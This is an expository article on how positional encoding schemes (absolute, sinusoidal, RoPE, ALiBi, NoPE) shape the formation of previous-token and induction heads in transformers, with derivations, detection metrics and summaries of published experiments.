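# How positional encoding affects the formation of previous-token heads and induction heads

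## Previous-token heads, induction heads and the ways a transformer is told about position

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, that continues a pattern already present in the text. If the sequence A B has occurred and A comes up again, the head raises the probability of B as the next token. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and predicts. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described such heads in very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that they may account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. The evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. Induction heads have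 remained a standard example in the field. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use them as a case study three times in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks.

An induction head normally depends on a previous-token head, which sits in an earlier layer and puts most of its attention on the token immediately before the current one. The previous-token head has to distinguish that token from every other token in the context, but attention alone is almost insensitive to order. Designers therefore usually add a positional encoding. Several are in use, and they give the previous-token head quite different information about position.

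### Attention and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Each layer then reads from this vector through a linear projection and adds its output back. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. Whatever an early layer writes to it stays available to later layers unless some layer removes it. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one position to another. The feed-forward parts work on each position separately.

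At each position $i$ a head computes three vectors from the residual stream $x_i$: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The attention logit is the score that the query at position $i$ gives the key at position $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in a query or key. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one:

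$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(s_{ij'})}$$

The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. The sum in the denominator stops at $i$ because the causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In code, the mask sets the logits of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

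Queries and keys thus determine where a head attends, while values and the output matrix determine what it carries from there.

### The induction circuit

Given the sequence A B C A, preceded by a special start token, the model should predict B. It does this in two steps, each in a different layer.

In the earlier layer, the previous-token head at each position attends one place back and copies the identity of the token there. At B, it records that the previous token was A, writing this to a part of B's residual stream separate from the part that encodes B's own identity.

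In the later layer, the induction head at the final A forms a query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the marks and pays little attention to the tokens that carry them. Only one mark matches:

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Matches the final A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | preceded by the start token | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
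| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2 and copies the token there, raising the logit of B. According to Elhage and colleagues, when no mark matches, the head attends to the start token and has no effect. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

The link between the two heads is K-composition: a later head builds its keys from what an earlier head wrote. A little algebra shows the effect. If the previous-token head puts all its weight one place back, the residual stream at position $j$ after it has acted is $x_j + W_O W_V x_{j-1}$. The induction head's logit then contains the term

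$$\frac{(W'_Q x_i) \cdot (W'_K W_O W_V\, x_{j-1})}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where the primes mark the induction head's own matrices. This term compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$, and it is large when training has arranged the matrices so that identical tokens match. Heads can also compose through queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition). In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues took apart, only K-composition was significant, and it ran from a single first-layer head to the induction heads. That first-layer head was not perfectly sharp. It attended mainly to the previous token, but to a lesser extent also to the current token and to the one two places back.

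A previous-token head needs positional information and can ignore content. Suppose a first-layer head has no positional information, so that $x_i$ and $x_j$ contain only token embeddings. Its logit then depends only on which tokens are at $i$ and $j$. If the word "the" occurs right before the current token and also forty tokens earlier, both copies get the same logit, and no setting of the weights can favour the nearer one. An induction head relies mainly on content, because the earlier A B may be anywhere in the context and the head finds it by matching tokens.

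*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) formalizes the same division. It proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward blocks can implement a basic induction head. In this construction, the first layer does not need the query-key product, and the second does not need positional encoding.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a consistent result from trained models in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced the learned attention of previous-token heads with exact attention to the preceding token, which kept 99% of the loss difference that removing the head would have made. An equally simple stand-in for the induction head, which attended only to exact matches and to the first token, kept about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. Attention to the preceding token therefore accounts for nearly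 all of the previous-token head's effect on loss, while the induction head has some behaviour that the simple matching rule doesn't capture.

Position matters again in the second step when A has occurred more than once with different successors. Each successor then carries the same "preceded by A" mark, so a head that matches on content alone must split its attention among them. A head needs some information about order to prefer the latest occurrence.

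### Why one layer is not enough

The circuit spans two layers because a single head scores a pair of positions from what those two positions contain. In the first layer, the residual stream at B contains nothing about the A before it, so a head has nothing there to match against a later A.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a formal version of this intuition. In their task, the model must output at every position the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. A one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision can solve this on sequences of length $n$ only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. If the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols, a two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number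 of heads, a constant dimension and about $\log n$ bits, which makes $hmp$ exponentially smaller.

The proof uses a problem with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, Bob has an index, and Bob must name the bit at that index after a single message from Alice. Any method that always works requires a message of at least $k$ bits. The transformer's input interleaves Alice's bits with symbols that Bob chooses: a question mark just before the bit he wants, zeros before all the others, and one more question mark at the end. A transformer that solves the induction task outputs the wanted bit at the last position. Each head's softmax average over the sequence splits into a part that depends on Alice's tokens and a part that depends on Bob's, so Alice can send Bob a summary of her part in a number of bits proportional to $mp$. Her whole message then has a length proportional to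 $hmp$, so $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$.

The theorem holds however queries, keys and values depend on position, so a better positional encoding cannot make a single ordinary attention layer of modest size perform both steps of the circuit. The encoding can still change how easily a transformer builds that circuit. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers suffice, even for induction heads that match on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

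One-layer models can still have heads that prefer certain relative positions. Elhage and colleagues show one that attends to either the current or the previous token. So finding a previous-token head in a model does not prove that the model has an induction circuit.

### Five ways of supplying position

The oldest approach adds a vector for each position to the token's embedding before the first layer. This is absolute encoding. In its *learned* form, training sets the position vectors as it sets any other parameter:

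$$x_i = e(t_i) + p_i$$

where $e(t_i)$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $p_i$ is that position's own vector. The table of vectors ends at the training length.

The *sinusoidal* form keeps the addition but computes the vectors from a fixed formula. In a model of width $D$, the entries of $p_i$ come in pairs, numbered by $\ell$:

$$p_{i,2\ell} = \sin\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2\ell/D}}\right), \qquad p_{i,2\ell+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2\ell/D}}\right)$$

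The wavelengths run from $2\pi$ to $10000 \cdot 2\pi$ tokens. Vaswani and colleagues chose this function because they thought it would make attention by relative position easy to learn, since for any fixed offset, the vector at the shifted position is a linear function of the vector at the original one. In their translation experiments, learned position vectors gave nearly identical results.

*RoPE*, or rotary position embedding, adds nothing to the embeddings. It rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the logit becomes

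$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The second form holds because undoing one rotation and applying another leaves a rotation by the difference between their angles. The score for a given query and key therefore depends on position only through the distance between them, as *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) explains. The rotation acts separately on successive pairs of dimensions, and pair $\ell$ turns by $b^{-2\ell/d}$ radians per token, where $b$ is a constant called the base. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before. RoPE is the most common choice for standard multi-head attention, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026).

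*ALiBi*, short for attention with linear biases, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each logit:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i - j)$$

The slope $m$ differs from head to head, and the designer fixes it before training. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021), which proposed the method, used slopes of 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256 for models with eight heads. A token 256 places back loses 128 from its logit in the steepest head and only 1 in the shallowest. The penalty favours nearby tokens whatever the text.

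*NoPE* is the absence of any positional encoding:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad j \le i$$

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which all five schemes share, but here it is the only source of order. Without it, shuffling the input tokens would shuffle the outputs in the same way. The mask makes the outputs depend on order because the token at position 3 averages over three tokens and the token at position 300 over three hundred. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) notes that a model with masked attention can therefore pick up positional information with no explicit encoding. The argument above about the two copies of "the" still applies to the first layer of such a model, so any previous-token head has to get its positional information from computation in an earlier layer.

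We can compare the schemes by their positional kernels, where a kernel is a head's attention logit as a function of the distance between query and key. A previous-token head needs a kernel with a sharp peak at distance one. ALiBi adds a term to the content logit that decreases linearly with distance at a fixed rate. RoPE produces a kernel that is a sum of sinusoids. With absolute position vectors, the model learns a kernel from products of those vectors, and that kernel may differ between position 10 and position 1,000.

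The schemes also differ in where they put positional information. Absolute vectors enter the residual stream, so every later layer can read them and heads can copy them from one token to another. RoPE and ALiBi act at every layer but change only the attention logits, and Press and colleagues point out that the values, and hence each layer's outputs, contain no explicit positional information. Models with absolute encoding therefore have a second way to perform induction. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and retrieve its position vector. A later head shifts that vector forward by one and attends to the resulting position. This mechanism uses Q-composition instead of K-composition and needs position vectors that a head can copy.

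### How researchers detect the heads

Three measures recur in this literature, and the two that score individual heads take their usual form from Olsson and colleagues.

The *previous-token score* is the average attention weight that a head gives from each token to the one immediately before it, on ordinary text from the training distribution. A score of 1 would mean perfect previous-token attention. A softmax can approach this score but never reach it, because it leaves some weight on every token the mask allows. Accordingly, *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) lists a construction that retrieves the content of the previous position for idealized attention, which gives all its weight to the highest logits.

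The *prefix-matching score* measures the attention pattern of an induction head. The test sequence is a start token followed by 25 random tokens repeated four times. From the second repeat onwards, each token has at least one earlier copy, and the score is the average attention weight that falls on the token right after such a copy. The tokens are random so that ordinary word statistics can't help. Because the score only measures where a head attends, a separate copying score, from −1 to 1, measures whether the head also raises the logit of the token it attends to. This second score is needed because Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying.

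*Loss on the second copy* measures the performance of the whole model rather than of individual heads. The model reads a random sequence twice, and the experimenter records its prediction error on the second pass. If tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can average less than about 10.8 nats (the natural logarithm of 50,000) on the first pass, but a perfect induction circuit would bring the loss on the second pass close to zero. A low loss shows that the model can repeat the sequence but not how it does so, because a model that uses position vectors as pointers would also achieve a low loss, just as one that uses K-composition would.

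### Abrupt formation

The induction circuit tends to appear suddenly. Olsson and colleagues (2022) examined 34 transformers at intervals throughout training, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In every series of models with more than one layer, prefix-matching scores rose sharply in a narrow window early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in their main account and 1 to 3 billion in the small models. For the large models, the window came 1–2% of the way through training.

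In-context learning, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, jumped in the same window. It went from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there, whatever the size of the model. The change was large enough to show as a bump in the overall training loss. Ordinary one-layer models had no bump and never formed induction heads, but they could form them when their keys were altered to blend in the previous token's key.

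The evidence on timing is limited. Each model was trained only once, and the large models had only 14 or 15 snapshots, too few to show the shape of the transition well. The experiments also did not compare encodings. The small models used a hybrid of the absolute and rotary approaches, in which position vectors affect queries and keys but never enter the residual stream. The figure of a few billion tokens therefore comes from one family of models and one unusual encoding.

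*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small transformers on an artificial task and also found that loss fell suddenly as induction circuits formed, after which accuracy reached 99.99%. Cutting the first-layer heads off from the output, while leaving their contribution to the second layer intact, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. These heads had helped to reduce the loss directly earlier in training, but by the end they helped almost entirely through the induction heads.

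There are three views of how positional encoding affects the formation of previous-token and induction heads. The first is that absolute vectors make the circuit these heads form easiest to learn, because training can match each position to the one before it. The second favours RoPE and ALiBi, because a head that attends by distance works the same way at every position. The third is that the causal mask is enough. The views differ on how soon the circuit forms, what kind of circuit results, and whether it still works late in a long context or beyond the lengths seen in training.

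## The case for absolute position vectors: matching each position to the one before it

The case for absolute position vectors is that a model has to learn little to form a previous-token head. The head only has to match each position's vector with the one before it, which it can do in the first layer and without any information about the tokens.

### A lookup table of positions

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) contains the clearest version of the argument. It studies a small two-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences. After most tokens, the probabilities for the next token are fixed and depend only on the current one. The exceptions are a few trigger tokens. Within a sequence, the same token always follows a given trigger, but that token changes from one sequence to the next. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, use the same kind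 of data and compare a trigger to "Avada" in a text about Harry Potter, where "Kedavra" repeatedly follows it. The model can't predict what follows a trigger from memorized statistics, so it needs an induction circuit.

In the construction, the first layer's query matrix is the identity and its key matrix is

$$W_K = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^{\top}$$

where $T$ is the length of the context and $p_t$ is the vector for position $t$. Each term of the sum turns the vector $p_{t-1}$ into $p_t$. The key of the token at position 7 is therefore $p_8$, and it matches the query at position 8, which contains $p_8$ as well. Written out, and leaving aside the constant $\sqrt{d}$, the attention logit is

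$$x_i \cdot W_K x_j = \sum_{t=2}^{T} (x_i \cdot p_t)(p_{t-1} \cdot x_j) \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = i-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The approximation holds because the construction uses random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space, which are almost orthogonal to each other. The same property lets the head ignore content, so the matrix acts as a lookup table for positions. The residual stream $x_j$ contains a token embedding as well as $p_j$, but the embedding is almost orthogonal to every position vector, so it adds almost nothing to the sum.

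Because the table doesn't involve tokens, it also works for tokens that never occurred in training. Wang and Sato contrast it with a simplified relative encoding, in which the query is just the token embedding and only the keys contain positional information. With that encoding, the first layer has to associate each token in the vocabulary with the vector for "one place back". A token that never occurred in training has no such association, and Wang and Sato conclude that only the model with absolute vectors still attends from it to the preceding token. The comparison is a little unfair to relative encodings in general, since a query component shared by all tokens would avoid the problem.

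A logit of 1 against a background of 0 does not yet give a sharp head. If training multiplies the matrix by a factor $\beta$, the weight on the preceding token at position $i$ is

$$\alpha_{i,i-1} = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + i - 1}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is under 3% at position 100. With $\beta = 10$, it is above 99% at position 100 and still about 96% at position 1,000. So the model has to learn the right associations and make them strong.

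The head also has to learn 1,023 associations for a context of 1,024 tokens. Because the position vectors are unrelated to each other, learning to match position 8 to position 7 doesn't help it match 9 to 8. If the vectors are exactly orthogonal, the table of associations for a context of $T$ tokens has rank $T-1$, so it needs that many independent directions. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common sizes for a head's queries and keys, and a head of that size can store the table for 1,024 unrelated positions only in a compressed and noisier form.

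The second layer of the construction uses the same device for tokens. Its key matrix contains one association for each trigger, linking the token's embedding to the vector that the previous-token head writes when it copies that token. The matrices that produce this vector can keep their random initial values, because a random matrix maps each embedding to a new direction nearly orthogonal to the original embeddings. Only the key matrices of both layers and the output matrix of the second layer then have to change.

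The theoretical analysis trains these matrices one at a time, starting with the output matrix, then the second layer's keys, then the position table. The second layer depends on the first but can start learning before it, because the untrained first-layer head spreads its attention evenly, which makes the mark at B a blend of everything up to B, including A. That blend is enough for the second layer to begin matching tokens, and once it does, concentrating the mark on A reduces the loss.

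*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) later found the same division of labour in a trained model. The model had two attention-only layers with one head each. It was trained on lists of items and labels, and scored only on its prediction of the last item's label. The first layer attends to the previous token using the position vectors, and the second uses the retrieved content to find the label.

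### One rotation for every position

The table becomes much smaller if the position vectors follow a regular pattern, as sinusoidal vectors do. For a sine-cosine pair with frequency $\omega$, stepping back one position is a rotation, by the addition formulas for sine and cosine:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega(i-1) \\ \cos \omega(i-1) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega & -\sin\omega \\ \sin\omega & \cos\omega \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega i \\ \cos \omega i \end{pmatrix}$$

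The rotation matrix does not depend on the position $i$, so the same matrix maps position 8 to 7 and position 900 to 899. If the query matrix applies this rotation and the key matrix leaves the position vector unchanged, the sine-cosine pair contributes $\cos(\omega(\Delta - 1))$ to the logit, where $\Delta = i - j$ is the distance between query and key. This positional kernel reaches its maximum at $\Delta = 1$ for every query position.

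For a pair with frequency 1, the logit is 0.54 for the current token, 1 for the preceding token and 0.54 for the one before that. One pair is not enough, however, because a cosine repeats. At distance 7 the logit is back up to 0.96. Adding a pair with frequency 0.5 removes that false peak:

| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | −0.65 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
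| Frequency 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.07 | −0.42 | −0.80 | −0.99 |
| Sum | 1.42 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.12 | −0.92 | −1.07 | −0.52 | −0.03 |

With these two frequencies, the next false peak comes at distances 13 and 14, and further pairs can suppress it. Every pair peaks at distance one, and with enough different frequencies, the peaks all coincide nowhere else within the context. Pairs with long wavelengths do little to separate neighbouring tokens. A pair with a wavelength of 1,000 tokens gives the preceding and current tokens logits that differ by about 0.00002, so the head's sharpness has to come from the high-frequency pairs.

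Elhage and colleagues used this argument to explain how their one-layer models could prefer certain relative positions. They noted that it works for any offset and applies equally to fixed and learned sinusoidal vectors.

The rotation and the lookup table are closely related. If $R$ is the step-back rotation for one pair, then $p_{t-1} = R\,p_t$, and the sum that defines the table becomes

$$\sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^{\top} = \Big(\sum_t p_t\, p_t^{\top}\Big) R^{\top} \approx \frac{T}{2}\, R^{\top}$$

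The approximation holds when the context covers many wavelengths of the pair, because the squares of sine and cosine then average one half and their products average zero. Storing the associations one by one therefore produces the rotation. More importantly for learning, each position adds to the same few numbers, so training at position 8 also improves the head at position 900, which would not happen with random vectors.

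Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, needed a layer that copies the preceding token as a first step in searching a graph. They gave a machine-checked proof that one layer with a constant number of heads can do this with sinusoidal encoding. For a graph with $N$ nodes, whose description can run to about $N^2$ tokens, the parameters need only about $\log N$ bits of precision. This supports the claim that the step takes little model capacity with absolute vectors, but the lemma also covers any other encoding that lets a head of constant size select a relative position.

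A model that can represent the rotation won't necessarily learn it. The best evidence on learning comes from Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They trained attention-only transformers with sinusoidal vectors on lists of short blocks of tokens, giving each block a random offset in position. They proved that, under certain assumptions, if gradient descent starts within a small set of weight patterns, it stays there. For a model with two layers and one head in each, this set has 28 dimensions. One of them is a matrix that maps every position to its predecessor.

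In the trained model, learning concentrated on four of the 28 directions. One was the predecessor matrix in the first layer. The second matched the current token against the marks, and the third read out the token that the second layer had retrieved, which completes the induction circuit. The fourth predicted the next token directly from a memorized association. When Musat and colleagues restricted training to these four directions by projecting the weights back onto them after every step, the model learned in much the same way as an unrestricted one. In this setting, a previous-token head therefore forms through the growth of a single coefficient, the one on the predecessor matrix.

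The setting favours that result. The theory assumes orthonormal embeddings and fixed value matrices, and random offsets make the task look the same at every position. Ordinary training usually starts each sequence at position 1, so it lacks this uniformity.

A simple positional step also does not guarantee that the circuit forms early. In the same experiments the memorized association came first and slowed the induction circuit down, because an example that the model already predicts correctly produces almost no gradient. If a fraction $f_r$ of the tokens are rare, and common tokens depart from their usual partner with frequency $f_v$, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction

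$$f_r + (1 - f_r) f_v$$

of its former size. With both frequencies at 10%, that is 19%. Repetition works in the other direction: if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long context, the gradient is about $b$ times as large. These effects come from the data and may outweigh a modest difference between encodings.

Learned position vectors start out with no pattern, but GPT-2's developed one during training. According to *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, they lie along a helix, which explains why many individual entries look like sine waves when plotted against position. A reader's comment under the post adds that three dimensions hold almost all of the positional information. Moving back one position along a helix is a rotation about its axis plus a small shift along it, so a head in GPT-2 could use roughly the same step everywhere. The post does not explain why training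 produces this shape. It also does not establish that the model's previous-token heads rely on it, a question covered later in the discussion of finished circuits and of GPT-2's head 4.11.

### Position and content in one vector

Absolute vectors share the residual stream with the token embeddings. If $W$ stands for the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$, the logit in the first layer has four parts:

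$$(e_i + p_i)^{\top} W (e_j + p_j) = e_i^{\top} W e_j + e_i^{\top} W p_j + p_i^{\top} W e_j + p_i^{\top} W p_j$$

The lookup table and the rotation both belong to the last part. A clean previous-token head needs this part to be large and the other three to be nearly constant across the context. Those three vanish almost by definition in the construction with random vectors, but they need not vanish in a trained model.

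*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* separates some of these parts in a real model with two attention-only layers. The model comes from TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, and its previous-token head is head 3 of the first layer. The author ran the model with position vectors alone, with token embeddings alone, and with both, averaging over random tokens.

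With positions alone, the head behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. The preceding token had the highest logit. The current token and the token two places back came next, with about equal logits, and all other tokens were far lower. The logits were symmetric around the preceding token, like the 0.54, 1 and 0.54 of the single sine-cosine pair. After the softmax, almost all the attention was on the preceding token.

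With token embeddings alone, the logits were flat apart from a high score for the special token that opens each sequence, and the softmax gave that token all the attention. In the full model, the head at position 8, counting from 0, divided most of its attention between the preceding token and the opening token. The current token and the token two positions back each received about 0.07.

Token content therefore makes the positional peak less sharp even when the tokens are random. One likely cause is layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. If the embedding and the position vector are orthogonal and equally long, adding the embedding divides the positional part of both the query and the key by $\sqrt{2}$ after rescaling, which halves the positional logit. A head then needs larger weights to attend sharply in the full model.

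The author also found one missing entry in the lookup table. With position vectors alone, the head could not attend from position 1 to position 0. Adding the token embeddings restored the usual attention pattern on average, but induction still failed when an ordinary token stood at position 0. After a sequence of the form A B ... A, the average probability of B was 0.055 if the first A was at position 1, and 0.0000072 if it was at position 0. The author suspects that induction fails there because the training data always had the special opening token at position 0, but notes that the fault could lie in the head's values or in the second layer rather than in the missing entry. Even so, absolute vectors allow such gaps, whereas a kernel that depends only on distance would treat the step from 1 to 0 like every other step.

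The same model has a second positional head in its first layer, which attends mainly to the token two places back. With positions alone, it gave about 0.59 of its attention to that token, 0.28 to the token one back and 0.10 to the token three back. With token embeddings included, its attention spread into something like a weighted average over the last five tokens. So absolute vectors can support offsets other than one, though much less precisely in this case.

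### Other routes to induction

Because position is part of the residual stream, it also reaches the values. When a previous-token head copies the A before B, it can copy A's position vector along with A's identity. The induction head may not use the position vector, but a different circuit depends on it.

That circuit is the pointer route that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2. In the sequence A B C A, a first head at position 4 matches on content, attends to the earlier A at position 1 and copies the vector $p_1$ into the current residual stream. A later head rotates $p_1$ one step forward to $p_2$ and uses it as a query. This query best matches the token at position 2, so the head attends to B and raises its logit. The first head also matches the A at position 4 with itself, which adds $p_4$ to the copied vector. This does little harm, because the later head rotates $p_4$ to $p_5$, and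 the causal mask hides position 5.

The two circuits described in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) both make one comparison between tokens and one between neighbouring positions. K-composition compares positions in the first layer and tokens in the second, while Q-composition, the route that uses pointers, does the reverse. Because the pointer route has no previous-token head, a model with absolute vectors could perform induction well and still have low previous-token scores in every head.

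Neither Olsson and colleagues nor Elhage and colleagues could observe this route in their own models, because their hybrid encoding keeps position out of the residual stream. Where the route is available, it seems to be the harder of the two to learn. *Induction heads*, an illustrated guide, reports that Q-composition heads seem to form less easily because the model must move positional information between tokens and then compute with it, though the guide adds that much depends on architecture. The experiment by Musat and colleagues fits this, since their two-layer model learned a previous-token head even though position vectors were in the residual stream from the start.

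Several versions of the ordinary circuit can also compete. In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, the previous-token head and the induction head can sit in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied the starting strength of two of the token-matching components and recorded which circuit won. The boundary was sharp between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and each of the other two, which need layer 2 or layer 3 for something else. It was gradual between the two circuits that begin in layer 1, which share a previous-token head.

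The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to win only when its own matching component and that of the competing circuit in layers 2 and 3 were both strong at initialization, probably because the competing circuit suppressed the third circuit. All of these models had the same encoding and task, so researchers who train only one model per encoding could mistake a chance effect of initialization for an effect of the encoding.

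Some induction heads read from more than the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues later corrected an error in the software behind their diagram of how heads compose in a two-layer model. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The researchers suggest that keys with information from several tokens let a head match more than one preceding token.

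### The cost of one association per position

The main objection to absolute vectors is that, if they have no shared pattern, training has to establish a separate association for each position, and late positions get little signal. *Birth of a Transformer* reports that its own model formed associations faster for early positions than for late ones, and that the same happened when all the parameters were trainable. Wang and Sato make this weakness at late positions their main criticism, citing a theorem by which the strength of each association falls roughly as one over the position.

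The objection is weaker if the vectors follow a regular pattern. With sinusoidal vectors, what the head learns at early positions should carry over to late ones, and the helix in GPT-2 suggests that learned vectors can acquire a similar regularity during training. Until they do, the model has to learn each pair of adjacent positions separately. Even after it has learned every pair, it can't match positions beyond the last one that has a vector. Measurements late in the context and beyond the training length are needed to tell whether these limits affect trained models in practice. They are covered after the comparison of how soon each encoding forms the circuit.

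## The case for rotary encoding and ALiBi: attending by distance

With absolute position vectors, a previous-token head works the same way at every position only if the vectors follow a regular pattern and the head learns to use it. RoPE and ALiBi build distance into the attention logit, so a head that learns to attend one place back at position 8 does the same at position 900 with the same weights. A RoPE head's attention can peak at any distance, but only if its queries and keys hardly depend on the tokens. ALiBi doesn't require this, but its penalty always favours the current token over the preceding one.

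### RoPE's kernel as a sum of cosines

Let $\theta_\ell$ be the angle, in radians per token, by which RoPE rotates pair $\ell$ of each query and key. Each pair of dimensions is a small vector in a plane, with a length and an angle. Suppose that in pair $\ell$ the query has angle $a_\ell$ and the key has angle $b_\ell$ before rotation. At positions $i$ and $j$ the angles become $a_\ell + i\theta_\ell$ and $b_\ell + j\theta_\ell$. The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Adding up the pairs gives

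$$s_{ij} = \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \cos(\theta_\ell \Delta + \varphi_\ell), \qquad A_\ell = \frac{|q^{(\ell)}|\,|k^{(\ell)}|}{\sqrt{d}}, \quad \varphi_\ell = a_\ell - b_\ell$$

where $\Delta = i - j$ is the distance. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, base their analysis of rotary models on this form. Each frequency has one amplitude and one phase, and position enters only through $\Delta$. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 pairs, so 128 numbers fix its whole kernel for a context of any length. The lookup table for 1,024 unrelated position vectors needed 1,023 separate associations.

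For a previous-token head, every phase should be $\varphi_\ell = -\theta_\ell$, so each key starts one step of rotation ahead of the query. Each term then becomes $A_\ell \cos(\theta_\ell(\Delta - 1))$ and peaks at distance 1. Sinusoidal position vectors produce the same kernel when the query matrix rotates the query's position vector back one step.

Here too, only the high frequencies separate neighbouring tokens well. At distance 1 a term exceeds its value at distance 0 by $A_\ell(1 - \cos\theta_\ell)$, which for small angles is about $A_\ell\theta_\ell^2/2$. Dividing the frequency by ten therefore divides the lead by about a hundred:

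| Frequency (radians per token) | Lead over distance 0, for amplitude 1 | Amplitude that gives the preceding token 100 times the weight of the current one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 920 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 92,000 |

However, the fastest pair cannot single out the preceding token by itself, because its cosine repeats. At a frequency of 1 radian per token, the preceding token scores 1 and the token 45 places back scores 0.9998. A head that attends sharply to the preceding token therefore needs several high frequencies whose phases line up there.

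Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, proved that this kind of construction works in general. For any nonzero query and any distance, some key gives the highest logit at that distance. They also proved that a RoPE head can put as much of its attention on the preceding token as one likes, up to any fixed sequence length. Since no whole number of tokens corresponds to a whole number of turns, the peak at distance 1 is unique, and longer queries and keys make it sharper. One frequency is enough for the proof, but a head with only the fastest frequency would need a very large amplitude, about 29,000, to give the preceding token 100 times the weight of the one 45 places back.

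These results contradict a common explanation that RoPE helps by making attention decay with distance. That explanation assumes that the query and key point in the same direction before rotation. Barbero and colleagues show that if they are random Gaussian vectors instead, the expected logit is zero at every distance. RoPE therefore has no built-in preference for nearby tokens, and training can set the distance at which attention peaks.

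### Queries and keys that hardly depend on the token

The amplitudes and phases in the formula come from the queries and keys, which the head computes from tokens. If the amplitudes and phases vary from token to token, the head has no single kernel. With absolute position vectors, one part of the first-layer logit depends only on positions. A RoPE logit has no such part, so the head has to create one by giving all tokens nearly the same query and nearly the same key. This is the shared component that was missing from Wang and Sato's simplified relative encoding.

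Cheng and colleagues found heads that attend by distance in three trained open models that use RoPE, Google's Gemma-7B, Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran 500 prompts from LongBenchV2, a benchmark of long texts, cut each to 6,000 tokens, and looked for heads whose attention to the token at some fixed distance averaged at least 0.1. They left out the first four positions, which attract unusually high attention in many models. All three models had such heads at distances from 0 to 4. Gemma-7B had 39 heads at distance 1, six at distance 2, two at distance 3 and one at distance 4.

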